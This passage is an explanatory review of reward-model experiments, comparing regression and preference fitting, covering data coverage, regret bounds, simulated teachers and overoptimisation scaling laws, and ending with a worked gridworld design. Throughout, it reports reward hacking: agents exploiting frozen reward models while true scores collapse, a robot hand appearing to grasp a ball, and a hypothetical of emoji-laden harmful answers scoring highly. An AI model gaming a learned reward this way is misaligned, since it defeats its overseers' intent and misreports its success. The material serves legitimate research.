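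The resulting policies performed poorly. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It could play extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained Pong player loses many more points than it wins, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but little that winning one is good.

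Christiano and colleagues attribute the poor results to changes in the policy's behaviour during training, which meant that the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The standard version used the same kind of error-free labels, with the same number for the robot tasks and 500 more for Atari, so it differed mainly in when the researchers collected them.

This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of coverage. But collecting labels throughout training adds examples of both more skilled play and whatever mistake in the reward model the current policy is exploiting, and the experiment doesn't show how much each helps.

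### Freezing the reward model from a successful run

A reward model might avoid both gaps if its data came from a whole training run, from the first attempts to the final policy. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen models of this kind in nine games. The original runs used 6,800 synthetic comparisons, 500 from the start and the rest from later in training. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

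The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had learned alongside them, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the true score collapsed while the predicted reward rose dramatically.

The frozen models did not come from failed runs, and a poor fit to the original data doesn't explain all of the failures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model fitted to synthetic preferences had tracked the true score well on the original agent's play, but a new agent still found behaviour that the model overvalued.

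Ibarz and colleagues think imprecise timing was part of the problem. Their models generally matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so they could assign roughly the right amount of reward but at slightly the wrong moment. If a model rewards the steps just before an event, an agent may be able to repeat those steps without completing the event.

When the reward model keeps learning, new labels correct exploitation. Once the bad behaviour becomes common, it appears in the clips chosen for comparison, and training on those labels lowers its predicted reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance during this kind of training, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent exploitation only with frozen models.

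They also tested label errors separately, while the reward model was still being trained. Error rates of 5% to 10%, similar to those of their human annotators, had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. A frozen model might be more sensitive to such errors, because no later labels can correct its mistakes.

### What can a low test error guarantee?

The experiments leave open whether a sufficiently accurate reward model would always be safe to freeze. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that it would be if the data covers everything, but that the accuracy required depends on the data. They measure a model's error as the average absolute difference between its rewards and the true ones, relative to the range of the true reward:

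E_D[ |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ] / range(R)

D is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Given an error limit ε and a regret limit L, D is *safe* if every reward model with an error of at most ε on D leads to a policy with regret below L. The policy is assumed to be the best possible one for the learned reward, so the definition leaves out failures of reinforcement learning.

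If D gives every state-action pair some probability, then some error limit above zero makes it safe. Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition in a summary of the paper:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × range(J)/range(R) × min D(s, a) × L

Here range(J) is the difference in true return between the best and worst policies, and min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest state-action pair. Suppose a task has 1,000 pairs, the data covers them equally, and we want regret below 0.1. Since (1 − γ) × range(J)/range(R) is at most 1, the condition requires an average error below about 0.007% of the reward's range. If the rarest pair makes up a millionth of the data, the limit falls to about 0.000007%. A better proof could not relax this condition by more than a factor of √2.

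The second result starts by fixing the error limit, ε. Suppose a bad policy visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model could give all those pairs the highest reward in the task and be right everywhere else. Its average error would be below ε, but the bad policy would be optimal under the learned reward.

If there are enough bad policies with no state-action pairs in common, no dataset is safe. With 200 such policies, at least one must account for no more than 0.5% of the data, so an error limit of 1% can't rule out a reward model that scores it highly. For a language model, Fluri gives the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers would be very rare in the training data, so a reward model could score them highly with almost no increase in its test error.

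Both the guarantee and the negative result apply to regression on single steps. The guarantee applies because the average absolute error is never larger than the square root of the mean squared error. The negative result applies because the harmful model above is wrong on only a small part of the data, and by at most the full range of the reward, so its mean squared error is also small.

Only the negative result clearly carries over to preferences. Fluri and colleagues show that when the absolute error is low, many common training losses are low too, including preference losses. A model that has a low absolute error but favours a bad policy can therefore also have a low preference loss. But a low preference loss doesn't imply a low absolute error, because even error-free preferences don't determine the sizes of the reward gaps.

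They also prove a negative result for language models trained on Bradley-Terry preferences with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. If every prompt has a bad response that the initial policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, a reward model can predict the preferences almost perfectly and still lead to a policy with high regret, despite the penalty.

These negative results all concern the worst case. A single harmful reward model makes a dataset unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is still unclear how much these cases explain failures in practice.

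### How much is due to the labels, and how much to coverage?

A reward model can fail to train a good policy even when its labels are accurate. The Pong agents failed with error-free comparisons, and the regression models of Michaud and colleagues trained much weaker Atari policies despite exact labels. The Pong result is stronger evidence that coverage matters, because the standard version used equally accurate labels from a wider range of play and did much better.

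The HalfCheetah experiment is harder to interpret because longer sampler training changed which segments were compared, and so may also have changed how many labels were wrong. McKinney and colleagues drew their preferences at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which produces wrong labels more often when two segments have similar rewards.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding coverage fixed while changing the labels. For each of ten control tasks, the researchers drew segments from 20 saved versions of four expert agents, so skill levels varied. A program rated segments from 1 to 10 according to their true returns, or compared pairs. The researchers fitted reward models to the ratings by squared error and to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, then trained new policies on the frozen models.

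They also tried two kinds of label based on groups of similar state-action pairs. One gave the average reward of each group and was fitted by squared error, and the other compared two groups and was fitted as a preference. Reward models fitted to these labels generally trained the best policies. Since this held for both regression and preferences, the choice of what to label may have mattered more than the loss. But these labels also described single steps instead of segments of up to 50 steps, which could account for their advantage.

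In three of the ten tasks, some label types produced policies as good as the expert. In others, such as the swimming and four-legged robots, the learned rewards did significantly worse than the true reward, even with error-free labels and data from many stages of training.

None of these experiments varied both the type of label and the range of behaviour while keeping everything else the same. They show that a reward model fitted by either method can fail when its training data covers too narrow a range of behaviour, but not which method works better on unfamiliar behaviour.

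## Which method is the better experimental control?

An experimental control is a condition that differs from the one under study in one known way. Regression on a known reward lets an experimenter fix more properties of the learned reward, which usually makes it easier to change one thing at a time. Preferences are closer to the feedback that people give, so they are the better choice when the experiment is about that feedback.

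### What the experimenter can set

| Property | Regression | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Comes from the labels | Depends on training choices, or on the noise that the model assumes |
| Zero point | Comes from the labels | Undetermined if all segments have the same length |
| Label noise | None, or any amount added to the scores | None, or any chosen rate of wrong choices |
| Data coverage | Choice of transitions or segments | Choice of segments, and of which ones to pair |
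| Where errors fall | A wrong reward of a chosen size at a chosen step | Wrong choices between whole segments |

The last row matters for experiments on how policies exploit mistakes in a reward model. Suppose an experimenter wants the model to overvalue one grid square by 0.5. With regression, they can add 0.5 to the label for every move onto that square. With Bradley-Terry preferences, they would have to set the preference labels so that segments crossing the square beat otherwise equal segments about 62% of the time, and the network might still spread the extra reward over neighbouring steps.

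### From the true reward to human preferences

An experimenter can get from the true reward to human preferences in four steps. Each step is meant to measure the effect of one change, but most steps also change something else.

| Step | What it measures | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward to regression-fitted reward | Errors from finite data, the network and its training | The network may receive inputs that the true reward ignores |
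| Regression to error-free synthetic preferences | The effect of replacing scores with choices | The loss, the information per label, the scale and the zero point |
| Error-free to noisy synthetic preferences | The effect of wrong labels | The noise may reveal the sizes of the reward gaps |
| Noisy synthetic to human preferences | The effect of using people | What the raters value, when they make errors, and which behaviour they label |

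Switching from scores to choices changes the most factors at once. Fitting both methods to the same pairs of segments, as suggested earlier, reduces this problem, but only regression is given the size of the score difference in each pair.

A control that Kaufmann and colleagues used for response times could separate these effects. They shuffled the times between comparisons, left the choices alone, and trained the same model again. The benefit depended on matching each time to the right comparison, so it came from the information in the times and not from the more complicated loss. An experimenter could similarly shuffle the sizes of the reward differences among pairs while keeping each pair's winner. If regression does equally well on the shuffled sizes, any advantage it has over comparisons doesn't come from knowing how large the differences are.

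The comparison between noiseless and noisy preferences is cleaner if the program adds noise by reversing a fixed share of the choices at random. Unlike labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, these reversals add errors without adding information about the sizes of the reward gaps.

### B-Pref: simulated teachers with adjustable faults

For experiments with noisy preferences on control tasks, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated teachers. Each teacher is a program that compares two segments using the known task reward. It first computes a weighted total for each segment of H steps:

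G_γ(σ) = Σₜ γ^(H−t) r(sₜ, aₜ)

It then prefers σ¹ to σ² with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−β[G_γ(σ¹) − G_γ(σ²)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings. The teacher chooses at random if β is 0 and makes fewer errors as β grows. Setting γ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight, to imitate a rater who mostly remembers the end of a clip. (An agent's discount factor does the opposite and gives later steps less weight.)

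Three further settings imitate other human habits. The teacher discards a pair if neither total reaches a skip threshold, and it declares a tie if the totals differ by less than an equal threshold. With probability ε, it reverses its final choice. Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time:

| Teacher | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β unlimited, no faults | Always picks the higher total |
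| Stoc | β = 1 | Makes more errors on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of choices at random |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | Equal threshold above 0 | Labels close pairs as ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment 65% of the weight |

They set both thresholds to 10% of the current policy's average reward over a segment's length, because reward sizes vary between tasks. They did not adjust β for this, although reward size affects its error rate too. If two segments' total rewards differ by 0.5, the Stoc teacher picks the worse segment 38% of the time. If all the rewards were ten times larger, it would do so only 0.7% of the time. Results with the Stoc teacher therefore reflect different amounts of noise on different tasks.

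Lee and colleagues tested two preference-learning algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE first trains the policy to explore widely, so that early comparisons cover more varied behaviour. For the walking robots, they divided each policy's true return by that of a control policy trained on the true reward, so each of these results is relative to the control. For the robot arms, they measured the policy's success rate.

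Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never give a wrong label, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which can. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal led to better policies than the Oracle, so forcing a choice on every pair isn't always best, even if every choice is correct.

The researchers also tried to reduce the harm from wrong labels by changing labels of 1 to 0.95 and labels of 0 to 0.05. This gave only marginal gains in a test with the Mistake teacher. With a softened label, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of about 2.9, whereas the correction for random answers described earlier lets the gap grow.

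B-Pref has no regression condition, and all its tasks have dense rewards. Its Oracle formula labels the second segment as preferred whenever the two segments' total rewards are equal. If an experimenter used this formula in a sparse gridworld, where most random pairs are ties, it would produce thousands of meaningless preferences. Setting an equal threshold slightly above zero fixes the problem.

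### How human errors differ from simulated ones

The Mistake teacher's errors are independent of what happens in the clips, whereas people are more likely to err when a clip is hard to judge. In the Atari game Qbert, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. They suggest this may be because short clips of the game are confusing.

People also affect which behaviour receives labels. Contractors worked at uneven speeds, so their labels could cluster in a narrow part of training. One contractor didn't follow the schedule, which made progress on the hopping robot irregular. A simulated teacher answers immediately, so it would not reproduce this effect even if its error rate matched the contractors'.

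The instructions given to raters also matter. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to choose the clip in which better things happen and to judge only events they saw in it. This amounts to asking them to compare total reward within each clip, as the simulated teachers do. Without such instructions, raters may also consider what the behaviour will lead to after the clip ends, as the regret experiments of Knox and colleagues suggest.

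### One large reward model in place of people

Open-ended text has no reward function that can be written down, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model as the ground truth. This "gold" model had six billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, always labelling the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to fit "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

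They then optimised responses against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. They call this *overoptimisation*.

To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far a policy's responses have moved from those of the initial policy. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-N sampling is approximately:

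d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the one in B-Pref). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d) fit better. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000.

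The known gold score helps to separate two kinds of proxy error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in proxy score is then real, so a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has a gold score about 1 point above average. Further optimisation would still raise the gold score, but more slowly than the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the proxy becomes unreliable on responses unlike its training data.

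They also found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training for four passes over the same data didn't.

#### Why this design uses preferences, and what regression would add

The gold model stands in for people who compare responses, so fitting the proxy to preferences is the faithful choice. The experiment should expose the proxy to the same loss of information as human data would. The gold model's exact scores also have no direct human meaning, because a model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point.

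Gao and colleagues had to allow for this when they compared models. They shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They also rescaled the proxies using the gold model's preference probabilities, because labels that always favour the higher score don't include those probabilities.

A regression condition would show how much overoptimisation comes from reducing scores to comparisons. The experimenter could fit a second set of proxies to the gold scores of the same responses, after subtracting each prompt's average score so that both methods learn only differences within prompts. If the gold score rose and fell in the same way when policies were optimised against these proxies, losing the sizes of the score differences would not be the main cause of overoptimisation. If the gold score reached a higher peak, some of the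 overoptimisation would come from using comparisons.

Neither version can measure the difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. One of their examples is a robot hand from earlier research that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also warn that the results might not transfer to people because reward models tend to make similar errors to one another.

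#### Later experiments with a stand-in model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gold and proxy reward models, and tests training sets of 10,000 and 20,000 examples, each with 0% and 25% label noise. Overoptimisation was more apparent with less data, and in some cases the gold score fell from the start.

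In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the cleanest test of label noise. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They labelled the same 300,000 pairs twice, once by always choosing the response with the higher gold score and once by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model. The two sets of labels differ on 33.6% of the pairs. For each proxy size, they kept the initial weights, the order of the comparisons and the test responses the same, so only the labels changed.

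Aouad and colleagues predict that when data is the limiting factor, the best achievable gold score grows in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. With the smallest proxy and best-of-N sampling, a fit of this form explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. They left tests with human preferences, and with policies that they train, to future work.

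By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two training methods that differ in more than one respect. Its gold model, a 32-billion-parameter language model that compares stories, learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The study used the gold model's labels to train two kinds of smaller judge. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before choosing a story, and "Answer-Only" judges choose immediately.

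Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Raychev and colleagues note that this doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge a worse source of rewards, because the Thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning and the Answer-Only judges by imitating the correct answers. They also caution that the ranking depends on their gold model. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

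### Information leaks in benchmark tasks

An agent can sometimes learn a task from information that was never meant to be part of the learned reward, and may then do well even if the reward model is poor. The opposite problem occurs when the true reward depends on something raters can't see, which makes human labels look worse than they are.

| Problem | Why it spoils the comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
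| Episodes end when the agent fails | An agent with any positive reward per step learns to avoid failing | Use a fixed length and put a penalty in the true reward |
| The reward includes penalties that raters can't see | A program can use them in its labels, but people can't | Remove them from the reward in every condition |
| The screen shows the score | The reward model can read the score instead of learning the task | Cover the score before collecting any data |

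Christiano and colleagues used all three remedies. They also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, which show progress as a score does.

It is important to cover the score before fitting the reward model, not just afterwards. Michaud and colleagues covered it after fitting to diagnose their Seaquest model, but for experiments on reward learning itself, they recommend removing the score from the environment.

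Shuffled labels can reveal leaks that the experimenter hasn't thought of. A reward model fitted to randomly shuffled labels should contain no information about the task. If policies trained on several such models consistently do much better than random behaviour, information about the task must be reaching them from somewhere else.

### Which method suits which question?

The true reward is the natural starting point for a study of how policies train, because a reward model only adds error unless the study is about learned rewards. For a study of learned rewards, regression is the better control because it keeps the reward's original scale and zero point. A change in exploration or learning speed is then less likely to come from an arbitrary change in the size of the reward. Regression also lets the experimenter place an error at a known step and see whether the policy finds it.

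Regression is also the better first choice for studying the internal workings of a learned reward. Michaud and colleagues chose it because they expected exact labels to give a more faithful reward than noisy human data, and that expectation made the network's wrong rule more striking. Their methods can also detect differences that don't affect behaviour, such as those caused by potential shaping. Preference fitting would add an arbitrary scale, and often an arbitrary constant, to the differences a researcher has to rule out. But a finding about regression-fitted networks might not hold for the preference-fitted networks that developers use, so a researcher who wants to generalise should repeat the analysis on one of those.

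If people will be giving preferences, a study of robustness to human error needs to fit its reward models to preferences. The control is then a model fitted to error-free choices on the same pairs. Adding noise to regression labels tests what would happen if people gave noisy scores instead.

To study a whole human-feedback pipeline, the experimenter should train the reward model on preferences and use the same kind of loss, policy and training algorithm as the real system. A gold model provides a true score to measure against. Regression on the gold model's scores is useful as an extra condition, but using it instead of preferences would remove part of what the experiment is meant to study.

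### A worked design for the gridworld

Michaud and colleagues' gridworld, where the goal is in one of two opposite corners, is small enough to test the fitting method and the data separately. The experiment below tests whether another fitting method would avoid their network's mistake of rewarding grids with no visible goal, and which method degrades more when the data comes only from experts.

Every run lasts 200 steps. The agent starts in the centre of an 11-by-11 grid, ten moves from either corner, and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. The next step returns it to the centre and places a new goal at random. The best policy reaches 18 goals per run. Because every run has the same length, adding a constant to the learned reward doesn't change which policy is best, and the end of a run gives no information about the task.

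#### Conditions and data

The experiment compares the true reward with four learned ones:

| Condition | Labels | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | None needed | – |
| Single-step regression | 100,000 step rewards | A network replaces the exact reward |
| Regression on differences | 10,000 differences between segment totals | Labels no longer show which step earned the reward |
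| Error-free preferences | 10,000 choices or ties | The loss changes from squared error to Bradley-Terry |
| Noisy preferences | The same, with 10% of clear choices reversed | Some labels are wrong |

All four learned rewards use the same 20,000 five-step segments, arranged in 10,000 pairs. In half the pairs, exactly one segment reaches a goal. The rest are ties, split evenly between pairs where both segments reach a goal and pairs where neither does.

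A segment can't contain two goals, since the corners are ten moves from the centre. The difference between two segments' totals is therefore always −1, 0 or 1, and a choice or a tie is enough to determine it. Regression on differences and error-free preferences thus have the same information, so comparing them tests only the effect of the loss function. To test the effect of losing the sizes of the differences as well, the experimenter could repeat the study with corners worth 1 and 3.

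The experimenter should build two datasets with the same number of pairs of each kind. One contains only expert play, and the other draws equally on a random policy, a half-trained policy and the expert, with the same share of successful segments from each. An expert that takes the shortest path never enters the two quarters of the grid that lead to the empty corners, but a new policy will explore them early in training.

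#### Seeds and measurements

For each learned reward and each dataset, the experimenter fits ten reward models, each with a new data sample and new initial weights. The methods share these samples and initial weights, and the two preference conditions also use their pairs in the same order. The experimenter then freezes each model and uses it to train five new policies. This gives 80 reward models and 400 policies, plus 50 policies trained on the true reward.

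Before training the policies, the experimenter standardises every reward, including the true one, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation on a shared set of test transitions. Without this step, the noisy preferences would probably also produce smaller rewards. If 10% of clear choices are wrong, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the two options' rewards differ by about 2.2. If no choices are wrong, the difference grows until something else limits it.

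There are three main measurements:

- the number of goals that each new policy reaches, both during training and at the end
- the EPIC distance from the true reward, on transitions from random, half-trained and expert policies
- the model's output on handmade grids with no goal or two goals

The five policies trained on one reward model share its errors, so they aren't five independent results. The experimenter should average their scores, which gives ten averages per method, and compare the methods pair by pair. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 2 goals, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.6 goals.

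#### What each result would show

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Single-step regression trains worse policies than the true reward | Fitting errors matter even when the labels are exact |
| Regression on differences does worse than single-step regression | The network assigns reward to the wrong steps |
| Error-free preferences do worse than regression on differences | The Bradley-Terry loss works less well on this task |
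| Noisy preferences do worse than error-free ones | Wrong labels are harmful at a rate of 10% |
| One method loses much more than the others on expert-only data | That method depends more on broad coverage |
| Every method rewards grids with no goal, on both datasets | The wrong rule comes from the data, where a missing goal always means success |

If the policies perform equally well but the handmade grids reveal different rules, the original task is too easy to expose the errors. The experimenter could then add an object that deletes the goal and train new policies.

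A human condition can use a subset of the same pairs. At three to five seconds each, 1,000 comparisons would take one person 50 to 85 minutes. The experimenter should refit the synthetic conditions on the same 1,000 pairs, randomly reversing as many labels as the person got wrong. If the human labels still train worse policies, the difference comes from which mistakes people make, not how many.
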